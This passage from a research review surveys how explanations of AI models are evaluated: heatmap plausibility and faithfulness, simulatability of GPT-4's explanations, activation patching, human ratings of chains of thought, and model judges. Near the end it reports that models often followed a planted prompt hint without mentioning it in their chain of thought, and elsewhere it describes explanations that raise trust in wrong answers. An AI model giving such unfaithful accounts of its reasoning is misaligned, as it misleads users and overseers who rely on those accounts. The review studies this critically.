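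*AttributionLab* designs the network as well as the data, so the features the network uses are known for certain. But the paper warns that testing only on designed networks might be biased. An explanation method could do well on these networks and still fail on networks that learn from data.

### The case against scoring plausibility

Most real models have no planted feature, so researchers often compare their explanations with human labels instead. In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that agreement with people should not be used to measure an explanation's quality. They say that pursuing such agreement is sometimes harmful and never makes a model more understandable, transparent or trustworthy.

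They argue that making an unfaithful explanation more plausible makes it more deceptive, because people assume that it describes what the model did. A faithful explanation can move closer to human reasons only if the model itself starts to use those reasons, which may make the model less accurate.

They also argue that people expect good reasons to go with right answers. When explanations look equally good for right and wrong predictions, users who don't notice this will trust the model too much, and those who do may stop trusting even its correct predictions.

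Jin and colleagues accept that people find implausible explanations hard to understand. In their earlier study, neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that missed relevant areas of a brain scan to ones that included irrelevant areas, because they could not make sense of the extra areas. Crowd workers who rated animal heatmaps for Mohseni and colleagues had the opposite preference. But Jin and colleagues blame the form of the explanation, because a heatmap leaves the doctor to work out that the bright area shows tumour enhancement and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. An explanation that stated these steps could be clear even if its content was new to the doctor.

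Others still want explanations to be plausible. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation, and Dembinsky and colleagues include it among the qualities to aim for because it helps people interpret and accept explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never asked how the algorithm worked, and suggests that an explanation that fits their situation may help them more than exhaustive technical detail. It also cautions that an explanation can make sense to a user without being faithful or true.

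These arguments show why a developer might want plausible explanations, but not that a plausible explanation is a good one. Making explanations easier to accept is a doubtful benefit when the model may be wrong. Still, Jin and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong for cases like the coloured shapes, where we have independent reasons to believe that the network uses the object a person would name. In those cases, agreement with the human answer is a reasonable test of faithfulness.

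Jin and colleagues do allow plausibility as an intermediate step. Researchers can calculate how well each explanation matches a human label, then check whether the match is better when the prediction is correct. If it is, users can take an odd explanation as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues ran a similar test on chest X-rays, and the heatmaps mostly failed to separate correct reports from false ones. Jin and colleagues would also let developers report overlap as a result about the model, but not about the explanation method.

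### Using disagreement to audit models

An auditor can treat a mismatch as possible evidence of a fault in the model. *Shared Interest* (2021) considers both how much the explanation overlaps with the human label and whether the prediction was correct, and identifies eight recurring patterns in image and text models. For example, if the prediction is correct but the explanation lies entirely outside the human label, the model may have used a shortcut. If the prediction is wrong but the overlap is high, the model may have used the right area and misinterpreted it.

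In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average such scores over a whole dataset. In one experiment, they added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour identified the digit, and another on images with random colours. When the colours matched the digits, both networks were at least 98% accurate. With random colours, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

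The overlap scores revealed this without anyone having to suspect the square. The highest point of the gradient map was on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second. The second network's misses are not necessarily faults, because the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 is useful to a classifier but lies outside the human label, which contains only the strokes.

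A test with photos of faces shows more clearly how a narrow label can mislead. Bang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise smiles from photos in which hair colour almost always gave away the answer. It was 93.6% accurate on test photos with a similar bias but only 66.2% accurate on balanced ones, and the peak of its Grad-CAM map was never on the mouth. They then trained three classifiers on balanced photos and recorded how often the peak fell on each part of the face:

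| Classifier | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% |

A smile changes much of the face, and Bang and colleagues accept several features as valid reasons. If the human label covered only the mouth, classifier B would look as bad as the biased one. They suggest that B might even be the better choice where people wear masks.

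The scores also depend on the explanation method. Across a large collection of ImageNet classifiers, the average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. With plain gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because the transformers' maps tend to consist of rectangular blocks. An auditor should therefore compare only networks of a similar design, using the same method.

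A high score doesn't show that a model uses the right cues either. Bang and colleagues point out that a network might recognise apples only by their red colour, and its heatmap would still cover the apple. Heatmaps can also mark tags that a network ignores, so a low score is best treated as a reason to test the suspected cue directly, for instance by changing the hair colour in a photo.

### "Why dog?" and "why dog and not wolf?"

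An explanation and a human label can both be right and still disagree when they answer different questions. An annotator who is asked why a photo shows a dog might mark the whole animal. If asked why it shows a dog and not a wolf, the same person might mark only the floppy ears and the collar, because wolves also have fur, four legs and a tail. Suppose the first label covers ten patches and the second covers three of them. A heatmap that marks exactly those three has an IoU of 1.0 with the second label and 0.3 with the first.

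Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort such questions by whether they name an alternative and whether they concern a single class or a group:

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| With an alternative | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

There are also mixed questions, such as why a photo shows a husky and not some other dog. Ordinary deletion metrics test only whether the output for one class falls, so Elisha and colleagues propose four new metrics for questions about groups or alternatives.

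To score a map for "why dog and not wolf?", for example, researchers black out the warmest areas in steps, as they do for a deletion curve. At each step, they add the average fall in probability across the dog classes to the average rise across the wolf classes and divide by two. If the dog average falls by 0.10 and the wolf average rises by 0.06, the step scores 0.08. If blacking out the legs lowers both averages by 0.10, the step scores 0, because the legs were equally strong evidence for both.

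The choice of question can change which method looks more faithful. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos, Integrated Gradients beat SHAP on the ordinary deletion metric, but SHAP did better on all four new metrics. The researchers adapted methods to suit each question, so the metrics did not always score the same maps. Several of the researchers had also developed the method that scored best on all four new metrics.

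The metric for comparing two single classes seems flawed. Researchers delete the areas that favour the second-placed class over the predicted one, then measure how far the predicted class is ahead. But the predicted class was already ahead before the deletion, so a map that marks an irrelevant patch of sky could also score well.

Elisha and colleagues test maps against the model, not against people's answers to the same questions. Comparing contrastive maps with people would require new labels from annotators who know the alternative. Scoring these maps against existing labels can be unfair. For example, Zhang and colleagues scored contrastive elephant maps against boxes that show where the elephant is, which a contrastive map isn't meant to show.

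## How are explanations written in words judged?

A sentence can explain why a model labeled an image "dog" rather than "wolf" more directly than a heatmap can, for instance by mentioning the floppy ears. Researchers can score a heatmap by counting the pixels that match an outline of the dog. They can't do this with a sentence, so they ask people what they think of it or test whether the model behaves as the sentence would lead a reader to expect.

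### Ratings and reference reasons

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork, for religious reasons.

Raters can judge whether a written explanation is clear, whether its facts are right and support the answer, and whether it persuades them.

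Researchers can also compare the text with a reference, a reason that a person wrote for the same answer. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of a word, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning. An explanation can give much the same reason as the reference but share almost none of its words, as it would if the person had written "few restaurants there serve pork". A model's explanations can also match the references as well as a person's do even when most of them are wrong, as on e-SNLI.

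Raters and reference writers see the question and the answer, but not how GPT-4 got from one to the other.

### Does the reason predict other answers?

If GPT-4 answered "yes" because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, it should also answer "yes" to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered "no". The explanation was true and coherent, yet it would mislead anyone who used it to predict GPT-4's next answer.

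Chen and colleagues turned this kind of check into a measure called counterfactual simulatability. A language model first writes several new questions related to the explanation. People then read the original question, answer and explanation, and decide whether these imply an answer to each new question. They can use common sense for anything the explanation leaves out. If no answer follows, the researchers drop the question.

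Here is how that might look for the BLT. Only the first of the model's answers is real:

| New question | Answer a reader would infer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Do restaurants in Riyadh serve ham? | No | No |
| Is it hard to find a bookshop in Casablanca? | None | Dropped |

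Precision is the share of the remaining questions for which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, here 2/3 = 0.67. If *C* is the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x*) the inferred answer to question *x* and *o*(*x*) the model's answer, then:

precision = (number of *x* in *C* with *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)) / |*C*|

Generality measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in *C*

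One way to measure similarity is the intersection over union of the words in two questions, ignoring words such as "is" and "in". The pork belly and pepperoni questions share three of their six distinct words ("hard", "find" and "Casablanca"), so their similarity is 0.5. The Riyadh question shares no words with either. The average similarity over the three pairs is 0.17, so generality is 0.83.

Explanations need to be scored on both their precision and how many questions they apply to. "Moroccans rarely eat bacon" might have perfect precision but would apply to very few questions. "People in hot countries eat no meat" applies to many, but would probably lead to wrong predictions on most of them. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores.

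On yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written after it, which is surprising because only an explanation written first could have influenced the answer. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. On questions the model normally got right, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can at least detect an explanation that supports the wrong answer.

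People then rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. Each question had four explanations, one written before answering and one written after by each of two models. Within these sets of four, precision and plausibility had an average Pearson correlation of 0.012 and a rank correlation of 0.021.

Noise explains some of this, but probably not all. Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at only 0.388, and that much noise would shrink a true correlation by a little under 40%. The precision scores are noisy too, because each explanation had at most ten new questions and readers could infer an answer to little more than half of them. The study could therefore have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one should still have shown up.

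### Would readers have guessed anyway?

A precision of 80% may not mean the explanations helped, because people might predict many of the answers without them. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation.

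With explanations, people's accuracy in predicting the model rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than the gain in accuracy justifies. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but such a small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and some of it may come from having a second look.

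According to participants' notes, an explanation helped most when it stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned that US schools give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, which helped a participant predict the answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch.

Other explanations led people away from a correct prediction. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as "persuasive but not diagnostic".

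The choice of follow-up questions also mattered. Explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82% on questions that added background facts to the original question. On questions that reversed one of its assumptions, for instance by replacing a country's king with a president, they raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. A researcher could therefore make explanations look more or less useful by changing the mix of questions.

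### Looking inside the model

Another approach compares what happens inside the model when it produces the answer with what happens when it produces the explanation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) does this with activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run to another.

One of their examples describes two girls decorating a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains. The model has to decide whether it follows that the girls are in a room with red curtains. The test has four steps:

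1. Run the model on the original text and store its internal state at every word and layer. Suppose it gives "no" a probability of 0.90.
2. Change "blue" to "red" and run it again. The probability of "no" falls to, say, 0.10.
3. Repeat the second run with one stored state put back. If the probability rises to 0.50, that state has an effect of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Do this for every word and layer from the changed word onwards.
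4. Repeat the procedure for the words of the explanation instead of the answer, and compare the two grids of effects.

The score, called Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two grids. It depends on the pattern of effects, not their overall size. If three states have effects of 0.6, 0.1 and 0 on the answer and 0.3, 0.05 and 0 on the explanation, the score is 1. If their effects on the explanation are instead 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the score is about 0.03.

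Swapping words keeps the input natural, which avoids a common objection to deletion tests. But the score does not depend on what the explanation means. A false sentence about the curtains could get a high score if the model used the same internal states to write it.

Yeo and colleagues also used an older test, in which a program inserts an adjective or adverb into the input to try to change the model's answer, then checks whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. A model that copies the whole question into its explanation will always pass. A model also passes if its answer never changes, which was the case for 10% to 70% of the examples with the chat models, even though a stable answer doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

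The tests can disagree sharply. On a task about spotting statements that defy common sense, the smallest model without chat training scored −0.06 on Causal Faithfulness but 0.82 on a similar measure that uses SHAP values instead of patching.

### Why did two studies disagree about plausibility?

Yeo and colleagues found that more plausible explanations were also more faithful, which seems to contradict the near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision. But GPT-4o, rather than people, rated their explanations, by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements, such as that the explanation was clear or had enough detail. It was also given explanations written by people for the same examples, so it may have given higher ratings to explanations that resembled those.

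GPT-4o may partly explain the different results, but the unit of comparison probably matters more. Chen and colleagues compared explanations of the same question, whereas the positive correlation seems to come from differences between six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, three with chat training and three without. Chat training raised Causal Faithfulness for every model size and task, and it also teaches models to write clear answers. Larger models also tended to score higher on both plausibility and faithfulness. The two scores could therefore rise together across models even if a given model's more convincing explanations were no more faithful than its others.

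The precision results fit this account. GPT-4's explanations were on average about six percentage points more precise than GPT-3.5's. This difference is easy to see when comparing averages, but it is small compared with the differences between individual explanations.

The studies also measured different things. An explanation can draw on the same internal states as the answer and still do little to help predict the model's answers to other questions. To find out whether GPT-4o caused the difference, researchers would need to have people rate the Gemma explanations and then compute the correlation separately for each model. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because their sample was small.

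### How do people rate chains of thought?

Recent language models often write long chains of thought before answering. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated four kinds of text for questions about which events happened at the same time. The texts were raw chains of thought from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards from the chains, and short, correct derivations that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. Each person saw five examples of only one kind.

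| Text | Could follow each step (1–5) | No major gaps (1–5) | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Derivation by a program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

Participants liked the raw chains least. But when the researchers trained four smaller models on the different texts, three of them answered most accurately after training on the raw chains, while the derivations were among the least useful. So a text can help a model learn a task even if people find it hard to read.

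Two items in the questionnaire are labelled "faithfulness", one about gaps in the reasoning and the other about consistency with the given facts. Both measure the quality of the argument, so the low scores for raw chains are not evidence that the chains misdescribe what R1 did.

Such ratings reveal little about a model's process. Participants rated the derivations 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, but a program had assembled the derivations from the passage, so they did not describe any language model's reasoning.

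### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) directly tested how well people understand chains of thought. They took chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the rewritten sentence meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one.

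Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked sentence, and they could see how the marked sentence would begin if the influential one were missing. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

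On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right in 40% of cases. Levy and colleagues call this a shared illusion, which seems too harsh, because the popular choice was right more often than the average person. Participants were right 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9% with Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, so something about Qwen-3's chains seems to have drawn people towards the wrong sentence.

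One question helps explain why the task was so hard. In it, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence in the chain that gives the distance did not matter, presumably because the model could still read the number in the problem. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan its next step instead of restating the distance.

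A participant who chose the sentence containing the number had a sensible idea of what the argument needs. But participants were supposed to identify the sentence that changed the wording that followed, and the final answer might have been the same without that sentence. The results therefore show that people can't identify which sentence changed the later wording, but not that they misunderstand what determined the answer.

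In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure how much a reasoning step affects the model's final answer. They stop the chain of reasoning just before the step, let the model finish it 50 times and record the share of runs that reach the original answer. They then do the same from just after the step. The step's importance is the difference between the two shares.

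In one chain of reasoning about a geometry problem, the model suggests it may have set up the problem wrong and checks again. This step does not change the probability of its final answer. Later it suggests the error may be in the coordinates of point A, and this step raises the probability from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have little reason to treat the two steps differently. Language models asked to find the important steps did better than a simple baseline but still missed much of what the measurements showed.

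Sometimes hardly any step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer. With a small Qwen3 model, 24% of responses were already likely to end in the correct answer from the first step without its "thinking" mode, and 61% were with it. In such cases, the reasoning may be a valid solution that made little difference to the model's answer.

### Do ratings follow correctness or faithfulness?

People's ratings of explanations contain some information about whether the model is right. In a fact-checking study that Sun reports, participants judged explanations more useful when the model was correct or highly certain.

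*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises several other experiments that give less reason for confidence. In one, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, although showing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In another, people who saw a single response found unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

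A rater cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by knowing whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far answers depended on reasoning steps other than those that should support them. This kind of unfaithfulness had no consistently clear relationship with whether the answer was correct, but it tended to be greater when the model was less certain of its answer.

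A chain of thought can be correct and readable but leave out the real cause of the model's answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B, and check whether the model switches to B. Du and colleagues cite studies in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. A rater who saw only the chain of thought could not tell that the hint had influenced the answer.

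### Explanations of images

Models that explain their answers about images can also err by describing something that isn't in the picture. Early work relied heavily on comparing explanations with reference texts. The e-ViL benchmark, published in 2021, combined three datasets of images with human-written explanations and compared automatic text scores with people's ratings. METEOR and BERTScore correlated best with the ratings, but only weakly. Ambsdorf notes that participants found the leading models' explanations generally convincing, and that the benchmark had no score for faithfulness.

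Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, measured both the faithfulness and the plausibility of explanations. Their method finds the ten artificial neurons that contributed most to a classifier's output. It briefly describes what each neuron detects and where in the image it was active, and GPT-4 turns these descriptions into a paragraph. For a photo labelled "lakeside", the paragraph mentions water in the lower half and mountains in the upper half.

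Five laypeople and five experts who had each published on explainable AI rated 300 pairs of images and explanations from 1 to 5. They compared the method with an image captioner and NLX-GPT, a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers. Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.53).

The researchers also tested faithfulness by having people act on the explanations. In one test, annotators covered the parts of the image named as reasons in the explanation. In another, they read the explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of descriptions, and the researchers switched those neurons off. If the explanation is faithful, the classifier's label should change.

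| | Captioner | NLX-GPT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand, experts | 4.94 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Easy to understand, laypeople | 3.70 | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| Convincing, experts | 2.16 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Convincing, laypeople | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.70 |
| Gives insight into the decision, experts | 1.74 | 2.14 | 3.40 |
| Gives insight into the decision, laypeople | 2.14 | 2.28 | 2.94 |
| Label changed after covering | 50% | 60% | 88% |
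| Label changed after switching off neurons | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The most convincing explanations were also the most faithful, but not the easiest to understand. Experts saw a larger difference than laypeople did, perhaps because they knew that a caption has no connection to the classifier.

The design of both faithfulness tests gave the new method some advantage. Its longer texts may have led annotators to cover more of the image, up to the limit of half. Its texts also drew on the same neuron descriptions that annotators later chose from, which made the matching neurons easier to find. As in the comparison of Gemma models, the results are averages for whole systems, so they don't show that a rater could pick out the more faithful of two explanations from the same system.

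### Does the stated reason depend on the image?

A model's explanation "because the man is holding an umbrella" may be based on the umbrella in the image, or on how often umbrellas come up with questions about rain. Ambsdorf proposed a test that calculates how much each part of the image and each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then scores how closely the two sets of values match. If the answer depended on the umbrella but the explanation depended mostly on the question, the score for the image would be low.

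To check the test, Ambsdorf took a model whose explanation-writing part received the question and the predicted answer along with the features used to answer, and removed the question and predicted answer from that part's input. This should force the explanation to rely on the same information as the answer. On a dataset of images paired with statements, the score for the text rose as expected, but the score for the image did not. On a dataset of questions about photos, neither score rose as expected. Either the changes didn't make the explanations more faithful, or the test could not detect the improvement.

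A more direct test is to remove part of the evidence and put it back. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) did this with a model that predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. The model uses inputs that include measurements from brain scans, spinal fluid and genetic tests, and a language model turns the contribution of each input into a report for doctors.

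Kamalov took 307 patients with complete data and hid the results of up to four expensive tests. If a report stated that a missing scan would not change the assessment, he could check by restoring the scan. For example, if the predicted risk rose from 35% without the scan to 60% with it, the report was wrong unless the threshold for a meaningful change was above 25 percentage points.

With no special instructions, freely available language models acknowledged missing tests only 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. But the models' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right in only 27% to 41% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. When a program checked the statements against the prediction model and sent errors back for correction, accuracy rose to 69%, and to 99.9% for a proprietary language model.

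These reports described another model's prediction, and the scan data came as measurements rather than pictures. Javadov and colleagues, whose work Kamalov cites, ran a similar test on models that take images and text and explain their own answers. When they removed the image or the text, the models overstated how sufficient the remaining evidence was for the answer.

### Inspecting automated scores

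Developers with thousands of explanations need scores that a program can compute. *ExCritique* gave 16 people with experience in machine learning a tool for inspecting three such scores, along with the image, question and explanation behind each one. All three run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

- **Visual Fidelity** turns each visual claim in the explanation into a question, such as "Is the shirt white?", and has a second model answer it from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
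- **Contrastiveness** hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation, then has a language model estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each option. The score is the support for the predicted answer divided by the total support for all options.
- **Concept Attribution** lists the things in the image that are relevant to the question and gives the share that the explanation mentions.

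One question asks about the relationship between a cow and a sheep in an image. The correct answer was "competitive", but the model chose "symbiotic" and wrote an explanation that also discussed competition. The explanation's estimated support was 0.915 for "symbiotic" and 0.995 for "competitive", so Contrastiveness was 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479. This score is a useful warning because it shows that the explanation supported the wrong option slightly less than the right one.

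The other two scores for this image are harder to interpret. Concept Attribution was a perfect 1.0 because the explanation mentioned both animals, but mentioning them doesn't settle how they are related. Visual Fidelity was only 0.333, partly because nobody can use a single photo to confirm a claim about how animals share resources. A good explanation that relied on general knowledge would lose points for the same reason.

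In another case, the model called a black shirt white, and its explanation scored close to zero on all three measures. The low Contrastiveness may not be due to the error. The program had hidden the colour words, leaving almost nothing in the text that could favour one colour over another, so a correct explanation of a black shirt might have scored just as badly.

An explanation can also score high when the model's answer is wrong. In one example, the model was asked which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles, and it wrongly answered that they were equal. Its explanation scored 0.75 for Visual Fidelity and 1.0 for Contrastiveness, the latter because it strongly supported the wrong answer.

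Participants noticed many of these problems themselves. They complained that some listed concepts were irrelevant, that the program missed ideas expressed in different words, and that some of the checking questions were uninformative. In ten minutes with the tool, they flagged an average of 2.44 explanations or scores as possibly faulty, compared with 1.69 with a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. Nobody independently checked whether the flagged items were faulty, so the tool may have made people more suspicious as well as more perceptive. Participants said the tool helped them understand how the scores behaved, but their trust in the scores did not clearly change.

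## Can a model stand in for the human judge?

Two of the three scores in *ExCritique* depend on a model's judgment. A model judge goes further and rates the explanation itself in place of a person. Yeo and colleagues used GPT-4o this way.

Whether a model is a good judge depends on its purpose. If it is used to predict how people would rate an explanation, its ratings have to match theirs even when people are wrong. For example, if people like a heatmap that covers the dog, the judge should predict a high rating even if the classifier used the lawn. The output of a judge that checks whether an answer or an explanation is correct has to match the facts.

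### Training a judge on the PASTA ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues used their 633,000 human ratings to train a model judge called the PASTA-score. It rates an explanation in four steps:

1. A program lays the heatmap over the photo. If the explanation is a list of concepts, the program turns it into a sentence with a template.
2. The encoder of an existing vision-language model, such as CLIP, converts the picture or sentence into a list of numbers. The encoder is frozen, which means that training does not change it.
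3. The program adds the label to these numbers.
4. A small scoring network turns the result into a predicted rating.

Only the scoring network learns. Its target is the most common of the five human answers, and it minimises a loss with three parts:

*L* = *α* *L*(similarity) + *β* *L*(squared error) + *γ* *L*(ranking)

The similarity part rewards predictions that follow the overall pattern of the human ratings, and the ranking part penalises putting explanations in the wrong order. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each part counts.

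Squared error alone could favor a judge that gives every explanation the same score. Suppose people rate three explanations 2, 3 and 4. Predicting 3 for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.67. Predicting 3, 4 and 5 gives a higher error, 1.00, even though it ranks the explanations correctly.

The scoring network receives no information about how the classifier works. It can learn which heatmaps people find convincing for the label "dog", but not whether the classifier used the dog in the image to make its prediction.

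### How closely does the PASTA-score match people?

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on images and explanation methods that were not in the training data. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa. Like ordinary kappa, it corrects for chance, but a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. These are the best results from four encoders, next to the agreement between a single annotator and the most common answer:

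| Question | PASTA-score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches my explanation | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 2. Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 3. Easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 4. Many could understand it | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 5. Change after light alteration | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 6. Change after strong alteration | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The human figures are somewhat too high, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the most common answer. If five people picked at random from five options, each would match the most common answer about 46% of the time, not 20%. The scoring network has no vote, so the true gap between it and a person is smaller than the table shows, though probably still large.

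On question 1, the PASTA-score's best rank correlation was 0.50, which accounts for 25% of the variance in ranks. Maximum sensitivity, the best of the computed metrics, accounted for at most 11%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the metrics covered only heatmaps, while the PASTA-score also covers concept lists. People generally rated concept lists lower, so the network could do fairly well just by telling the two formats apart.

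Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the other questions to lower agreement between annotators and less varied ratings. This is plausible for questions 3, 4 and 6, but it can't explain question 5, where annotators agreed as closely as on question 1. Questions 5 and 6 concern how much an explanation changed, but the network seems to receive only one version of it, so it may have no way to measure the change.

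Question 6 also shows why one measure of accuracy is not enough. Its lowest squared error was 0.74, better than the 0.99 for question 1, but its kappa was much worse. Almost everyone gave high ratings on question 6, so a model could get a small error by always predicting a high rating.

The researchers then used the score in place of people to compare CLIP classifiers of four sizes. For explanation methods based on activation maps, the score fell as the classifiers grew, mostly between the two smallest. It did not fall for methods that perturb the image. Sample heatmaps from the larger classifiers had stray bright spots in the background, which makes the result believable. But the score explains a quarter of the variance in people's ratings, so it provides only tentative evidence for this finding.

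### Checking one model judge against another

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA-score with the Human Saliency Imitator, a model that predicts where people look when they explain a label. In *HSI*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 62 people who each saw 160 photos and typed why the label fit the main object. Two data scientists rated the explanations. People whose gaze moved widely over the object tended to write better ones, so the researchers used only data from the 47 people who looked at the photos this way.

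The imitator combines CLIP's encodings of the photo and the label and outputs a map of predicted gaze. Since 160 photos are too few to train it from scratch, Yang and colleagues first trained it on a much larger set of gaze data from people who had been given no task. On photos left out of the final training, its maps had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ones.

That figure is hard to interpret without a control such as a centre-weighted blob. A version of the model that ignored the label had a correlation of 0.875, almost as high as the original's 0.882. Each photo had one main kind of object, so the model may mostly have learned to find that object.

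Yang and colleagues then used the imitator to score three explanation methods on 1,000 new photos. One was RISE, which masks a photo at random many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the classifier's output high. The score is the mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel between the heatmap and the imitator's map. The PASTA-scores are for question 1:

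| Method | Error against the imitator (lower is better) | PASTA-score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.442 | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.150 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

The two rankings are inconsistent, though Kazmierczak and colleagues say otherwise. The imitator ranks RISE well above Grad-CAM, while the PASTA-score ranks Grad-CAM very slightly above RISE. Both rank Guided Backpropagation last, so they agree on two of the three pairs, but a random ranking would agree on at least two pairs half the time.

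Even a perfect match would have been indirect evidence, because both columns come from models. The imitator predicts where people look and the PASTA-score predicts what they approve of, so the two could disagree even if both were right.

### Scoring single units of a network

Some researchers explain a part of the network instead of a single prediction. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated a test of how well people can understand one unit, such as a channel of a vision network.

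In the human test, people see some images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new images activates it more. The choice is easy if the unit responds to dogs' muzzles and hard if it responds to a mixture of unrelated things. In the automated version, a program makes the choice by measuring how similar each new image looks to the examples. The more reliably the program chooses correctly, the more interpretable the unit is.

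The human results used for comparison come from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected more than 130,000 responses for nine vision models. Zimmermann and colleagues report that their score correlates well with these results. The Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an interactive companion to their paper on the score, shows that the score also reproduces the human ranking of the models.

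This approach has an advantage over predicting opinions because each question has a correct answer. The correct image is the one that activates the network's unit more, so researchers can compare how often people and the program choose it.

If the aim is to find out what people can understand, a program that detects patterns people miss causes a different problem, because it will make a network look more understandable than it is. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tested computed measures of how clear and how similar a network's concepts look to people. The measures often outperformed the human participants, which the paper takes as a sign that they can be more reliable than people. They may well be more consistent, but consistency would not fix this problem.

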